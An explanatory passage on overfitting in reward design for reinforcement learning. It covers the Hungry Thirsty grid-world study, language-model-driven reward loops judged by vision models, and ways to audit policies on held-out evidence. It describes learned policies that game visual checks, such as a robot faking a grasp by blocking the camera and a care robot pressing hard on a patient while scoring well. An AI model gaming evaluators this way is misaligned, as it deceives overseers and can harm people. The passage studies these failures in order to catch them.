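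Knox and colleagues also warned, without testing it, that a reward tuned by trial and error might suit only the conditions it was tuned under, such as one learning algorithm or one length of training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. A simulated creature has 200 steps to move between food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The designer's reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

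In the first part, the team trained creatures on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as how much weight it gives to future rewards, retrained the creatures, and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations between settings were only 0.04 to 0.12. Across four learning algorithms and 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

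The same reward led to a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. The team had picked this pair because the gap was extreme. When they ran each algorithm 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the first result had exaggerated a real difference. Any team that keeps the best-looking of many policies can overestimate that policy for the same reason.

In the second part, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards. Booth and colleagues then retrained on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They called a final choice overfitted if one of the person's other rewards beat it by at least 20,000 points with any of the three. They left out eight people who had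 tried only one reward or had submitted one that failed even in the easiest layouts. Of the remaining 22, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, but submitted one that scored 1,031.

The 68% is hard to interpret, because someone who picked one of their own rewards at random would often have counted as overfitting too. A person counts as overfitting if any of their other rewards does better with any of three algorithms, and the first part had shown that rankings hardly carry over between algorithms. The figure shows that a reward that satisfied its designer often did worse elsewhere than one the designer had rejected, but it is weaker evidence that the tuning caused this.

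In a more basic mistake, 16 of the 30 final rewards described the wrong task in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants had ranked the four conditions by how pleasant they seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the highest return came from standing at the water and drinking forever.

These participants had a known score to aim at, and the study didn't involve camera views, so it can't show that developers overfit to what they see on video. That still seems likely for similar reasons. No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a modified version of the same grid world, but its 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards instead of tuning their own. It tested whether a measure of how well a reward matches someone's preferences would help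 them choose.

Language models can now run the whole reward design loop. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model writes several rewards, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the reward whose policy did best. ERA-U picks the best policy using a vision-language model's rating of the video frames, while ERA-S uses the environment's built-in reward and is otherwise identical. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second among the systems tested.

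Choosing policies by a visual verdict worked fairly well overall, despite the uneven accuracy of model judges. ERA-S had an advantage because it chose policies by a measure close to the one used to grade them. But neither version produced consistently successful and natural behaviour on the care-robot and humanoid tasks.

### Keeping some evidence out of the loop

The most direct defence is to judge the finished policy on evidence that played no part in shaping it. There are several ways to do this, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others:

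| Precaution | What it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A camera that nobody used during training | Behaviour that looks right from one side only | Reasoning only |
| A signal kept out of the loop | Harm that the verdicts never covered | One clear case, on a simulated care robot |
| Fresh starting states | Policies or rewards that work only from easy starts | A test of 30 rewards in a grid world |
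| A final audit by people who did not tune the policy | Habits and assumptions of the team | Reasoning only |

A held-out camera would almost certainly have exposed the robot that put its hand in front of the object. In a simulator, an exact replay can supply the extra view. But the camera is an independent check only until someone acts on what it shows, so a team that retrains after a rejection also needs a new camera angle. Suppose the team keeps the same angle, and the camera exposes 90% of fakes. If each new policy is another fake and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

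Signals are harder to reserve for auditing. A force reading showed that the care robot was pressing dangerously hard on a patient's arm despite a high built-in reward. This is good evidence that a separate signal can reveal what a score misses, though a single case doesn't show how often it will. But if a team keeps force out of training, nothing will teach the policy to be gentle. For important requirements, it would be better to train on one measurement and audit with another. For example, training could penalise the torque commands sent to the joints, while the audit uses a contact sensor on the hand.

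Testing from fresh starting states has the most direct support. Of the 30 rewards submitted to Booth and colleagues, 25 described the task correctly when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Someone who tested only neighbouring corners would have passed 11 rewards that failed with opposite corners. However, the study tested rewards in a tiny world, not robot policies on video. Fresh starting states also do not help against a trick that works from any starting state, such as blocking the camera.

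People who didn't tune the policy are more likely to question what the team has come to accept, such as a slightly odd gait that has been there since the first week. But if they watch the same footage, they will probably approve the same fake grasp as the team did, so they need new evidence too. The team should also tell them how many earlier policies failed the audit, because a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.
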